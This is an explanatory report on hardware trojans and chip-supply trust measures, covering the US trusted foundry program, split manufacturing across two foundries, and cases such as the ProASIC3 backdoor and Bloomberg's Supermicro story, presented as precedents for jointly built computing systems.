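# Split manufacturing and trusted foundries as precedents for jointly built computing systems

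## How can a manufacturer sabotage a chip, and why is it hard to notice?

Split manufacturing and trusted foundries are two ways of buying computer chips from manufacturers that the buyer does not fully trust. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. Under the trusted-foundry approach, a buyer orders only from factories that a government agency has approved. Under split manufacturing, two foundries each make part of the same chip, so that the more advanced and less trusted foundry never holds the complete design. Some buyers have also inspected finished chips, or relied on inspection alone. All these measures are meant to guard against hardware trojans, which are hidden malicious changes that someone at the factory could make to a chip that otherwise works as ordered. According to *A Real-World Hardware Trojan Detection Case Study*, by Puschner, Moos and colleagues,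 the US Department of Defense first raised this danger publicly in 2005.

### From design to packaged chip

A chip begins as a written description of what a circuit should do. Software translates the description into a netlist, a list of gates and the connections between them. (A gate is a handful of transistors that computes one simple logical function, such as outputting a 1 only when both of its inputs are 1.) Other software then positions the gates and routes the wires. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer of the chip, which the designer sends to the foundry as a file.

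The layout determines the patterns on a set of masks, the plates through which the foundry projects light to print one layer after another on a disc of silicon called a wafer. Each wafer carries many copies of the chip. Technicians test the copies, cut the wafer apart, seal the working pieces in packages and test them again, often at other companies in other countries. Outside firms also contribute to the design. *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) describes how designers combine their own circuit blocks with blocks from other firms, and may draw both with someone else's library of ready-made gates. The survey puts the chance that every party to a modern chip deserves trust at "close to zero".

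A foundry builds a chip upward from the silicon, starting with the transistors, which are called the front end of line (FEOL). It then adds layers of metal wiring, called the back end of line (BEOL), and joins each layer to the next with short vertical plugs called vias. A simple gate typically needs only the lowest two metal layers, and a memory block needs four or five. Longer connections run higher up. When two foundries split the manufacturing of a chip, the FEOL portion usually includes the lowest wiring layers too.

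Most companies that design chips are "fabless", meaning they own no factory. An advanced foundry needs capital, equipment and process knowledge that a single design firm could not replicate (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026, *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*). The designer therefore sends its complete design to a company it cannot supervise, and gets back sealed chips whose working parts are far too small to see.

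### Trigger and payload

A trojan typically has two working parts. The trigger is the rare condition that activates it, and the payload is the harmful thing it then does. A very small trojan might consist of a few gates that watch some internal wires, plus one extra gate on a wire the attacker cares about. The watching gates put out a signal T, which stays at 0 in normal use and turns to 1 when the wires carry a secret combination. The extra gate is an XOR gate, which puts out a 1 when its two inputs differ. It combines T with the original signal O:

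new signal = O XOR T

The gate passes O through unchanged until T becomes 1, then reverses it. If O is the signal that bars ordinary programs from protected memory, reversing it opens that memory to whoever set off the trigger. Other payloads shut the chip down on command or leak a secret key.

Someone can sabotage a chip without the foundry as a company taking part. Dorschel and colleagues consider an interceptor who alters the layout file on its way to the foundry, an intruder in the foundry's file storage, and a single employee with access to the files. The attack they study swaps one ready-made gate for another from the same library, such as an XOR gate for an XNOR gate, which always gives the opposite output. The normal production process then builds the altered design, so nobody else has to help. They used such swaps to design a trojan for Ibex, a small processor core, that gives an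 attacker powers the processor should block. A foundry that was malicious as a whole could do far more, even altering the chemical make-up of individual transistors. Dorschel and colleagues leave that case out because they consider no defence against an unrestricted attacker practical.

In *Hardware Trojan Insertion in Finalized Layouts*, Perez and Pagliarini (2021) took the role of a rogue engineer inside a foundry who adds a trojan to someone else's layout. They targeted a circuit for AES, a standard method of encryption, measuring about 0.28 by 0.27 millimetres. The circuit filled 73 per cent of its area, leaving gaps for extra gates. Their university, TalTech in Estonia, reports that the team had a real chip made with four trojans, and that all four leaked data as planned. A photograph of one measurement shows the chip sending out eight bits by varying its power consumption, a signal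 the team read with ordinary laboratory equipment.

Inserting the Trojan took a little over an hour with ordinary design software, according to SoS-VO's *The Threat of Hardware Trojan Horses Is Bigger Than We Have Thought*. That excludes the many months the team spent refining its method, and the target was one small block rather than a full processor. Still, an employee who had prepared in advance would not need long with the design file.

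A dishonest foundry can also cheat a designer without sabotaging anything. It can copy a circuit block and reuse or sell the design, or it can make more chips than the designer ordered and sell the surplus on the grey market. Theft and overproduction cost the designer money, but the chips still do what their users expect. A trojan harms the users, and a foundry can insert one without stealing the design or overproducing the chip.

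A defence against copying may do little against sabotage, because a thief needs more or less the whole design while a saboteur may need only one useful spot. *Protect Your Chip Design Intellectual Property* (Knechtel, Patnaik and Sinanoglu, 2019) reviews several such defences. In logic locking, the designer adds gates that make the chip compute wrong answers until the designer loads a secret key after manufacture. Surplus chips without the key are worthless. The protection against trojans is less direct, in that a saboteur who cannot work out the design will have trouble finding a good place for one. Layout camouflaging makes different gates look alike to frustrate a customer who takes a chip apart, and its usual form relies on an honest foundry.

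### Why ordinary testing misses a trojan

Factories test chips for accidental defects, such as a broken wire or a gate stuck at one value. Software derives input patterns from the designer's netlist, and the tester feeds them to the chip and compares its outputs with those expected from the netlist. A trojan added by the foundry isn't in that netlist, so the software generates no patterns to detect it. The test will expose the trojan only if a pattern happens to satisfy its trigger and the payload then changes something the tester measures.

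Suppose the trigger is one exact 64-bit number arriving at a particular part of the chip. The attacker chose the number and needs only one attempt, but a tester has to search 2⁶⁴ possibilities, about 1.845 × 10¹⁹. At a billion numbers per second, trying them all would take about 585 years, and finding the right one would take about 292 years on average. A ten-second test would have about a one in 1.8 billion chance of finding it.

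A buyer could split the search for a 64-bit trigger across a million identical chips and finish in a little over five hours, provided that all of them carried the trojan. But the attacker can easily prevent this by lengthening the trigger. Each extra bit doubles the search, so a 128-bit trigger would be impractical to find even with a billion chips. Recognising a 64-bit number takes only 63 two-input AND gates and some inverters, while industrial chips contain hundreds of thousands to millions of nets (electrical connections between gates), according to *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025). When the researchers planted trojan-like circuits in netlists of that size, representative machine-learning detectors failed to find them. The detectors had the altered netlist to work from, which is much more information than a buyer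 has with a sealed chip.

Even a test that happened to set off the trigger could miss the payload. A trojan like the Tallinn one sends data out through the power supply and can leave every computed answer correct. If the owner does discover a trojan, a software update can't remove it from the silicon, so the owner has to replace the chip or keep using it compromised.

### The public record

Nobody has publicly confirmed a trojan that a foundry put into a customer's chip. Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans* called the evidence for hardware trojans "anecdotal at best", and the examples researchers have cited since are only slightly stronger. *ATTRITION* (2022), a paper on evading trojan detectors, lists three examples to show that the threat is practical. Researchers built or designed the trojans in two of them. The third is the ProASIC3, a chip that people bought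 and used.

The ProASIC3, made by the American company Actel, is a field-programmable gate array, a chip into which customers load their own circuits. These circuits are often trade secrets, and Actel told customers that nobody could read them back out because the chip physically had no function for doing so. Sergei Skorobogatov of Cambridge University and Christopher Woods of Quo Vadis Labs examined the undocumented commands of the chip's test port. By measuring faint physical traces of the chip's activity, they extracted a secret key that let them read the customer's circuit. In *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip* (2012), they called the function deliberate and described it as the first documented case of its kind, but they also wrote that an outside analyst cannot tell who inserted such a feature or at what stage.

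Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012) reported that Microsemi, which had taken over Actel, said the chip had "no designed feature" for getting around the user's security. In a longer version of the reply, reproduced in Schneier's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), the company said that it disabled the internal test facility on every chip it shipped, and that only the customer's own passcode could open it. The researchers responded that the same key worked on four whole product families, that they could extract the passcode too, and that Microsemi did not tell customers about a fuse they had to set for full protection. Skorobogatov later wrote in *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research* that Microsemi had gone over the findings with the researchers and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface.

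By then much of the press had blamed China. Skorobogatov rejected this and told ZDNet Australia, in *China not behind US military chip backdoor*, that Actel had inserted the function. But the researchers' own publicity had invited the misreading. In a letter seeking government support, they described an American military chip "manufactured in China" and then a backdoor "inserted by the manufacturer". In Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), the security researcher Robert Graham criticised the researchers for hinting at China while disowning the hint, and Microsemi for passing over the fact that the read-back worked. Graham suspected that the function was a debugging tool the designers had left in. He argued that a foundry might switch a disabled function back on but could hardly add one this complex. The Tallinn chip shows that small additions are easier than his argument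 might suggest, but its four leaking circuits are far simpler than a key-protected read-back function. Most likely, the function was real and the designer included it for testing. An approved foundry would have reproduced it, and so would two foundries each making half the chip.

In the other famous case, Bloomberg Businessweek reported in October 2018 that Chinese military agents had added tiny chips, which looked like ordinary components, to server boards made in China for the American company Supermicro. The boards had supposedly reached Apple, Amazon and the US military. Meyer (2018), in *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*, counts 17 unnamed sources behind the story, six of them current or former senior security officials. If the story is true, the boards were sabotaged during manufacture, but at assembly rather than in a foundry.

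The companies denied Bloomberg's report in unusually plain terms. Apple (2018) said it had "never found malicious chips" in its servers and was under no gag order. *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story* (Fleishman, 2018) recounts that Amazon and Supermicro also denied the report, and that the US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's cyber security agency backed the companies. Joe Fitzpatrick, a hardware expert quoted by name in Bloomberg's article, said the attack it described was suspiciously close to a hypothetical one he had explained to the reporter. Bloomberg stood by its sources and cited more than 100 interviews. Supermicro then hired an outside firm to examine a sample of its boards, including the model shown in the article, and announced that the firm had found no malicious hardware (Supermicro, 2018). That review is limited in what it can prove because Supermicro commissioned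 it.

In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, the Cambridge researcher A. Theodore Markettos found the alleged device plausible, though he allowed that there were "few facts, and much supposition". Servers contain a small auxiliary computer that lets administrators reinstall software remotely. An implant on the wires between that computer and its memory chip could change a few instructions as they passed, making the server fetch hostile code over the network.

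Bloomberg published a longer version of its allegations in February 2021. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, noted that the new version relied heavily on anonymous or second-hand accounts, that Bloomberg had never retracted the original, and that none of the alleged spy chips had turned up in public. The last point is the most damaging, because Supermicro sold the board widely and an owner could find and photograph an implant a millimetre or two across.

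The same lack of evidence is a weaker reason to doubt that there are trojans inside chips, because the altered gates are microscopic and the trigger may never occur unless the attacker supplies it. There may also be few such trojans to find. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that US intelligence preferred to plant hardware in equipment on its way to the target, as Meyer points out, and a spy agency that can do this has less need to sabotage chips at a foundry.

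Chip buyers spent money and effort defending against an attack that had worked in laboratories but that nobody had detected in practice. Most were single buyers guarding against a single manufacturer. Rivals who split the training of an AI model would be in a more awkward position, because each would depend on the finished model and could tamper with its own share of the work. What can the chip buyers' experience teach parties who must build a computing system together without trusting each other?

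## Did buying only from approved foundries work?

In 2004 the US Department of Defense began buying its most sensitive chips from a foundry whose staff, premises and procedures the government had vetted. The arrangement, which began as the Trusted Foundry Program and later became the trusted supplier program, has supplied older kinds of chip for two decades. It did much worse with the newest kinds because it depended on a single company to make them, and that company was losing money on them.

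### One foundry, then a list

The National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications and intercepts foreign ones, had earlier used its own chip plant. It opened the plant in 1990, and the manufacturer National Semiconductor ran it, according to Blessing's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). But each new generation of chips needed a more expensive factory, and fewer companies could afford to build one. A defence official testified at a 2015 House Armed Services Committee hearing, *Assessing DOD's Assured Access to Microelectronics*, that the number of major leading-edge foundries had fallen from about ten to about four in a decade.

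In a memorandum of 10 October 2003, Paul Wolfowitz, the Deputy Secretary of Defense, called for a "Defense Trusted Integrated Circuit Strategy". According to the Department of Defense's *Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), a report to Congress, he wanted officials to identify factories that could serve as trusted sources of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for one particular use. He also wanted them to develop procedures for testing the integrity of chips and to keep a healthy commercial chip industry in the United States. The department had its first vetted supplier within months, but the testing procedures took far longer.

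Three more memorandums followed in January 2004. One was already titled "Expansion of the Trusted Foundry Program", which may be why some officials date the program to 2003. The NSA set up an office to run it and signed a contract with IBM, the only US company able to make the advanced chips that the military and the intelligence agencies needed. This was the first of two contracts with IBM, though some accounts treat them as one. According to the Potomac Institute, a policy research group, the first ran for ten years and expired in 2013. The second began in 2014 and could be extended through one-year options until 2023.

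The department then widened the program to companies that made older types of chip or did other parts of the work. *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (Mak 2015), testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, dates this expansion to 2006, and Blessing says it was under way by 2007. The new suppliers received a status they could cite when bidding for government work, but no guaranteed orders. By October 2015 there were 72 of them, including 22 foundries.

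The department relied on interim guidance until 5 November 2012, when it issued Instruction 5200.44. The instruction required weapons programs to identify the components their missions depended on and assess the risks in how they bought them. If a critical component was an ASIC made specially for the military, it had to come from an accredited supplier. This rule did not cover the ordinary commercial chips that fill most military equipment, or the reprogrammable chips called field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). The two leading FPGA companies were American but had their chips manufactured abroad.

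### What accreditation examines

The Defense Microelectronics Activity, a Pentagon agency, accredits companies. Kristen Baldwin, then a senior Pentagon engineering official, described the process to the House Armed Services Committee. The agency certifies that a company can handle classified information and can account for who has held a design or chip at every step. The company must have procedures to prevent deliberate or accidental changes to the design during manufacture and to protect it from being copied. It must also show that it has guarded against interruptions in supply. Its premises and staff need security clearances.

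Besides foundries, accredited suppliers include those that design chips, make masks, package and test the finished product, or act as brokers. A buyer who used accredited suppliers throughout would have vetted suppliers handling the design at every stage, from the first drawing to the sealed package. That would make attacks harder for the interceptors, intruders and lone employees whom Dorschel and colleagues consider. But if an employee with a clearance altered a design, accreditation alone would not reveal it.

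Accreditation does not involve examining each chip. At the hearing, a congressman asked whether the department stationed its own people in the foundries, as it does in some weapons factories, and whether it checked the chips on arrival. Baldwin answered "No", then explained accreditation. The department had laboratories that could examine chips, and in 2014 it had joined them in a network called the Joint Federated Assurance Center. Brett Hamilton, the Navy's chief engineer for trusted microelectronics, told the committee that the laboratories could do this work only "on a limited basis".

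"We can't really test our way out of this problem," Hamilton said. The department used hundreds of thousands of microelectronic parts. As an example, he passed around an opened chip of a 15-year-old design, which had about a million transistors. The largest commercial chip of 2015 had 20 billion, and a saboteur might need to add only a thousand. Hamilton wanted contracts to require suppliers to hand over their design files, because an examiner who knows what a chip should contain can check it faster and more cheaply.

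### How the program lost the leading edge

The industry labels each generation of manufacturing technology with a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a more advanced process. In 2015 the GAO counted anything at 90 nm or below as leading-edge, although Hamilton put the state of the art at 10 nm. Even under this broad definition, IBM was the only accredited supplier that qualified. Industry officials told the GAO that buyers made minimal use of the other suppliers, mainly because these did not offer the same technologies as IBM.

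Mak argued that the department's strategy addressed two risks, malicious content getting into chips and secrets getting out, but overlooked a third, reliance on a single source. In February 2005, the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, had urged prompt action on the supply of chips, but the department did not begin to assess its alternatives until IBM announced in October 2014 that it was giving up its chip factories. One congressman pointed out that the trade press had been reporting rumours of a sale for more than three years.

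IBM's reasons were commercial. Andre Gudger, the Pentagon official responsible for industrial policy, testified that the company expected to lose $750 million a year by staying in the business. The department was spending about $65 million a year on trusted services from all its suppliers. Doubling that budget and giving IBM the whole increase would have covered less than a tenth of the loss.

The contract gave the department little control over IBM either. It ran for one year, with ten optional renewals, which surprised members of Congress. Jackie Speier, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee, sarcastically called this "really smart." Baldwin replied that IBM had been the only bidder in an open competition and that these were the terms it would accept.

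The buyer was GlobalFoundries, formed in 2009 when the American chip company AMD split off its factories. Its main investor was Mubadala, an investment company owned by the government of Abu Dhabi. After the sale closed in July 2015, a program designed to keep sensitive chips out of foreign hands depended on a foundry backed by a foreign government. A survey soon afterwards found that 139 government programs used the foundry and that 120 of them required a trusted supplier.

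Officials tried to change as little as possible. The two former IBM plants kept many of the same staff, and an IBM unit outside the sale continued to oversee security. The government added rules on visitors, exports and joint business ventures, and gave the plants interim accreditation. Gudger told the House Armed Services Committee that the supply was safe for the next few years, but Mak told the same hearing that the GAO was not convinced it would last even one year. Gudger turned out to be right, since GlobalFoundries was still supplying the department in 2023.

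In 2018, three years after the sale, GlobalFoundries decided to stop developing processes more advanced than 12 nm. Blessing writes that from then on, the department's contracts could no longer guarantee it state-of-the-art chips. Foreign ownership probably doesn't explain the decision. IBM, an American company, had already left the business because it was unprofitable, and another American owner might well have made the same choice as GlobalFoundries.

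This decision is different from GlobalFoundries' sale of a New York plant to ON Semiconductor in 2019. That plant cannot have been the one at Malta, New York, because GlobalFoundries' *From Fab to the Field* lists Malta and Burlington, Vermont, as the company's accredited sites.

Officials told Congress in 2015 that Intel and Samsung were also making state-of-the-art chips in the United States, though neither belonged to the program. Even if they had joined, switching to them would not have been quick. Major defence contractors told the GAO that redesigning their chips for a different foundry would take years and cost at least millions of dollars.

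### Trust in the maker or evidence about the chip?

Even before GlobalFoundries gave up leading-edge manufacturing, some officials wanted to rely less on who had made a chip and more on verifying the chip itself. Baldwin told Congress in 2015 that better verification might let the department use ordinary commercial factories and stop depending on one supplier. She also mentioned research into splitting a chip's manufacture between locations. Hamilton expected his laboratories to verify chips independently "no matter what the source", because so many of the military's parts came from outside the program.

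The Department of Defense calls this approach evidence-based assurance. Its *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (Instruction 5200.50, 2025) defines the term as "justified confidence" based on a logical evaluation of evidence and data. The evidence can include test results, a chip's security features, precautions against counterfeits and the way the designer manages circuit blocks bought from other firms. It can also include the fact that an accredited supplier made the chip, so the new approach is an alternative to the old one but can also make use of it.

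Under Instruction 5200.50, which took effect on 27 June 2025, a military service or defence agency can use accredited suppliers, evidence-based assurance, or another risk-based method that its head has approved. For custom chips, it must still buy from accredited suppliers "when available". Blessing thinks the main purpose is to give buyers more options when no trusted supplier is available. A February 2024 revision of the 2012 instruction had already allowed purchases from other suppliers if the head of the service or agency approved.

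Those who favour evidence have a strong argument that accreditation does not cover every step in making a chip. An accredited foundry can faithfully manufacture a design that somebody corrupted earlier, through the design software or a bought-in circuit block. Rambus, which sells chip security technology and so has an interest in the matter, argues that buyers still need assurance about every step that takes place outside the accredited suppliers, though it does not propose abolishing accreditation.

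There are also good arguments for accreditation. Mak told Congress that leading-edge chips for critical weapons had to come from a trusted environment, which commercial plants abroad did not provide. Her office had reviewed research into verification and found that verification had its own risks and limitations. A department that orders chips with classified designs also needs to know who will see them. A test may show that a chip works properly, but it cannot show whether someone at the factory copied the design, and by then it would be too late to get the design back.

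How far evidence can replace trust depends on who gathers it. A buyer who relies on the maker's own test results is still trusting the maker to be honest. Testing in the buyer's own laboratory greatly reduces that reliance, but the laboratory may miss a trojan for the same reasons that ordinary factory tests do. The department could decide for itself whom to clear, so it never had to settle whose vetting counts. Rivals building a system together would have to agree on an inspector, and one side's security clearances might only alarm the other. They could more easily agree on a measurement that each could repeat.

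The NSA has tried to turn the idea into working instructions. Its *DoD Microelectronics* (2022) sets out three levels of assurance for custom chips and FPGAs. A program determines its level by assessing how badly the country would suffer if the whole system failed or an enemy subverted it, and how much the system depends on the chip. *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, a list of NSA publications, shows that the agency covered FPGAs first and had published recommended practices for them at all three levels by 2024.

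Guidance for ASICs, the chips at the centre of the 2012 rule, did not begin to appear until 25 August 2026, when the NSA published *Application Specific Integrated Circuit Best Practices – Threat Catalog* and *Application Specific Integrated Circuit Level of Assurance 1 Best Practices*. According to IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development*, the catalogue sorts the ways an adversary could compromise a chip into 18 categories. These include tampering with the design requirements, the computer systems, the design software and the bought-in blocks.

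The second document covers the lowest level, where a failure would weaken some government capability but leave the essential ones working. It rates threats by five factors, including the access an attacker would need and the cost of the attack. According to Rambus, the document still requires accredited suppliers unless a program requests a waiver, and recommends extra validation when any of the work is done elsewhere. The NSA plans two more reports for the higher levels, so there is no published guidance of this kind yet for the custom chips whose failure would do the most harm.

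### Paying for a way back

In September 2023 the department gave GlobalFoundries a new ten-year contract, with a first award of $17.3 million and a ceiling of $3.1 billion (GlobalFoundries, 2023). The contract secured a supply of chips at 12 nm and larger, which suit much military equipment, but it did not help programs that need the most advanced processes.

The Defense Department turned to Intel for the military's advanced chips. *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply* (Albon, 2024) reported on Secure Enclave, a program to create production capacity for them. The $3 billion came from the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking.

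An earlier program, Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C), prepared the way for Secure Enclave. It began in autumn 2021 and helped develop Intel's 18A process and the tools designers need to use it. Intel (2026) announced the program's completion on 28 July 2026. By then, defence companies had designed and tested early prototypes, and they can now go to Secure Enclave for volume production. The announcement describes readiness to manufacture, which is an earlier stage than having chips in working weapons.

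RAMP-C also addressed the problem that had undone the IBM arrangement, which was that military orders are too small to keep an advanced foundry in business. The program paid for test chips by IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia, as an Intel executive explained in Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out the defense program that paid Nvidia and others*. With their costs covered, these companies were willing to try a process whose design tools were still immature. The test chips do not commit them to placing large orders, but if they do place them, commercial customers will be sustaining the factory that the military needs.

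The department still relies on a single company. Intel describes itself as the only American company that researches, develops and manufactures leading-edge chips, which is close to the position IBM held in 2004. The program has a good record of securing access to mature chips and a poor record with advanced ones, and the remedy for advanced chips carries the same risk of relying on one company that caused the failure.

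### What it cost, and whether it kept trojans out

Accreditation does not seem to have made individual chips much more expensive. Officials told the House Armed Services Committee that prices ranged from under $290 for a small chip in one kind of prototype run to more than $3,300 for one made with an advanced process. They said a commercial customer ordering similar quantities from the same foundry would have paid about as much, so the expense seems to come from the small orders rather than from employing staff with clearances.

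The larger expense came from having no alternative foundry. Gudger estimated that losing the former IBM foundry would cost the department more than $1 billion. In a later written answer, Gudger and Baldwin put the cost in the hundreds of millions, so the figure was clearly uncertain. In November 2015 the department asked its branches to set aside money to buy lifetime supplies of the chips most at risk. Upgrading a domestic foundry to the 45–65 nm range, already well behind the state of the art, would have cost between $500 million and $2 billion.

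Even with access to an advanced factory, few military programs could afford to design a custom chip for it. Hamilton cited an estimate of more than $300 million for one such design at 10 nm. Many programs would buy a commercial chip instead, and accrediting more foundries would not bring those purchases into the accredited system.

The security record is harder to judge. Nobody has publicly reported a foundry trojan in a chip from an accredited supplier, but nobody has reported one from an unaccredited foundry either, so the lack of reports is not evidence that accreditation works. To find out, investigators would have to compare similar chips from both kinds of foundry, examining them closely enough to find well-hidden trojans. If sabotage is rare, even a large sample might contain no trojans.

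Vetting plausibly helped somewhat, by reducing the number of people who could reach a design and making tampering riskier for them. But the program also concentrated the chips for 139 government programs at one foundry, where a single disloyal employee with the right access might have reached several of them.

The evidence about counterfeits is firmer. The opened chip that Hamilton passed around at the hearing came from a counterfeit investigation, and he described growing concern about unauthorised copies, many of them badly made. A buyer who deals directly with the manufacturer and can trace every delivery should receive few of these. But the buyer could get most of this benefit from any honest foundry, accredited or not.

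## How do two foundries make one chip, and how far was the method adopted?

Accreditation did not give the Defense Department a lasting source of the newest chips. Split manufacturing could let the department use advanced foundries abroad, because the foundry that made the transistors would never receive the complete wiring design. According to the survey by Perez and Pagliarini, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed the idea around 2006 in a white paper to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, later built a program around it.

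### IARPA's program

IARPA presented its Trusted Integrated Chips program to prospective bidders in July 2011. According to the slides for that meeting, *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* (Polla, 2011), the program aimed to give the intelligence agencies the best performance that foreign foundries could offer, with "near 100% assurance" that nobody had added malicious circuits, and without disclosing sensitive designs. A foreign foundry would use 15 to 25 masks to make the FEOL, and a secure American plant would use one to eight to add the BEOL.

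Polla also described a more extreme version, in which the foreign foundry would make only a uniform array of transistors. The array would reveal nothing about the chip's purpose, and its regular pattern would be easier to inspect. But the resulting chip would be considerably worse than one with transistors laid out for its purpose.

In a draft call for proposals, the *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) Program Broad Agency Announcement* (2011), IARPA planned to start with the old 130 nm process and reach 22 nm within five years. The government would supply the foundry runs through MOSIS, a University of Southern California service that puts several customers' designs on one wafer. Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, would coordinate the two foundries' work.

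By October 2013 the shared wafers carried designs from six teams, according to Insights From Leading Edge's *IFTLE 167 IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7* (2013), a trade column reporting on a conference talk. GlobalFoundries made the transistors, and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, added the wiring. Each team then put its own specialised layer on top. Raytheon added an image sensor, Bell Labs optical components, Stanford a new type of memory, and Northrop Grumman high-frequency radio circuits. Carnegie Mellon added tiny mechanical devices, and Cornell gave an FPGA a layer for communicating by ultrasound. The program evidently covered new kinds of chip as well as a new security measure.

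The teams were by then moving to 65 nm, with 28 nm planned for 2014. The most advanced result mentioned in *Concerted Wire Lifting* (Patnaik, Ashraf and colleagues, 2021) is a 28 nm process that Samsung split between Austin, Texas, and South Korea. That is close to IARPA's 22 nm goal, but Samsung ran both sites, so it did not have to share its manufacturing secrets with a competitor.

### From one layout to one chip

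A designer normally works from a process design kit, a set of files that describes for the design software what a particular foundry can make. For split manufacturing, the designer needs a hybrid kit that combines one foundry's transistors and lower wiring with the other's upper wiring. The designer uses it to draw the whole chip, then divides the layout into a part for each foundry.

Walraven, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Failure Analysis and Process Verification of High Density Copper ICs*, describe how two foundries made one such chip. Engineers number the metal layers upwards from M1, and this chip had eight. The work went as follows:

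1. The first foundry made the transistors and layers M1 to M4, then sealed the surface with a protective film of silicon nitride 35 nm thick.
2. It shipped the unfinished wafers to the second foundry, which cleaned them and roughened their backs.
3. The second foundry added layers M5 to M8, the test pads, and vertical tungsten connections for stacking the chip with others.
4. Sandia tested the finished wafers electrically. Each chip had 6,016 test pads.

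The second foundry has to line up its masks with the pattern already on the wafer before it can add anything. A via that lands beside its wire may break the connection or touch a neighbouring wire.

The first foundry can stop only when it has finished a metal layer. Advanced foundries make copper wiring by a process called dual damascene. They etch holes for the vias and trenches for the wires above them, fill both with copper in one step, and polish away the excess. Each via is therefore a single piece with the wire above it, so the same foundry has to make both. The second foundry begins with the vias that stand on the first foundry's top wires.

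### Where to cut

The lower the cut, the more wiring the first foundry has to guess. If it makes only M1, it sees a mass of gates with almost none of the connections between them. As the cut moves up, more connections lie entirely within the first foundry's share, and fewer wires end at an open point where the second foundry will continue them. (How well the first foundry can guess the rest is the subject of the next section.)

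A low cut demands more of the trusted foundry, because the lowest wires are the finest. Patnaik and colleagues give the pitch of each layer, the distance from one wire to the next, for a typical 45 nm process. The finest wires the trusted foundry has to make have a pitch of 140 nm if the cut comes after M1, 280 nm after M3, 800 nm after M6, and 1,600 nm after M8. They recommend cutting where the pitch increases. A cut after M4, for example, reveals more to the untrusted foundry than a cut after M3, yet the trusted foundry still has to make wires at 280 nm.

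Polla acknowledged in his slides that the first wiring layers need the same manufacturing capability as the transistors. The safest cut therefore requires a trusted foundry with nearly the same equipment that the buyer went abroad to find. A higher cut lets the buyer use an older plant but hides less of the design.

The two foundries' processes must also fit together where they meet. Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues (2014), in *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication*, worked with a simple rule for this, which Perez and Pagliarini reproduce:

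minimum metal width (untrusted foundry) ≥ via width (trusted foundry) + 2 × enclosure (trusted foundry)

The enclosure is the margin of metal that the trusted foundry requires on each side of a via, so that a slightly misplaced via still lands on its wire. Two cases with invented dimensions illustrate the rule. Suppose the first foundry's narrowest wire is 100 nm wide and the second foundry's via is 70 nm wide.

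- With an enclosure of 10 nm, the via needs 70 + (2 × 10) = 90 nm. The wire is wide enough, with 10 nm to spare.
- With an enclosure of 20 nm, the via needs 70 + (2 × 20) = 110 nm. The wire is 10 nm too narrow, so the combination fails.

In the second case, the designer could widen the wires wherever a via lands, but this would take space from other wires. Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that two modern processes are compatible, because their rules also depend on whether a via sits at the end or in the middle of a wire, and on how many of its sides need a margin. Perez and Pagliarini add that a single permitted via shape is enough to make two processes compatible in principle, but designers need a choice of shapes to limit the space used and the speed lost.

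### The test chips

Vaidyanathan and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon made 130 nm test chips with the cut after M1, the most demanding place for it. They reported a negligible loss of speed and increase in area compared with making the whole chip at the offshore foundry.

Perez and Pagliarini describe two more designs from the same university, which GlobalFoundries in Singapore and IBM in Burlington made together. The Singapore plant also made conventional versions by itself for comparison. The first design was a small memory for processing images. The split version ran at the same speed as the conventional one, took up 75 per cent of the area and used 88 per cent of the power, in measurements on ten chips. But the researchers had used a better design method for the split version, so the savings did not come from splitting. The second design was a converter that turns digital numbers into electric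 currents. The differences between its two versions were too small to distinguish from measurement noise, which is better evidence that splitting did little harm.

The largest design was an asynchronous FPGA with 1.3 million transistors, which Hill and colleagues presented in 2013. In an asynchronous chip, each part signals to the next when it has finished, instead of following a common clock. The chip can therefore tolerate some wires being slower than expected, which is useful when two factories have made the wires. Perez and Pagliarini also mention a 65 nm split-manufactured test chip based on this FPGA.

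Their survey reports close to 0 per cent faults and a performance loss of about 5 per cent for the Carnegie Mellon studies and the FPGA as a group. These combined figures do not establish the FPGA's yield, the share of chips that worked.

The chip that Sandia tested had a yield of zero, because every chip on every wafer had a broken connection, a short circuit or both. Walraven and colleagues traced the broken connections to the upper layers, where etching had pierced a thin film at the bottom of some vias. The copper underneath had oxidised and blocked the contact. The second foundry could have made the same mistake on wafers it manufactured entirely by itself.

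The short circuits came from the handover. The second foundry had laid the wafers face down on a vacuum holder to roughen their backs, and this damaged the first foundry's protective film. Particles and cleaning chemicals then reached the copper in M4. Some wires lost their copper and collapsed, and elsewhere stray copper joined wires that should have been separate. The first foundry replaced its 35 nm film with three layers totalling 470 nm, and the second switched to a holder that touched only the wafer's edge. These changes reduced particles and defects, but the team was still working on the short circuits when it published.

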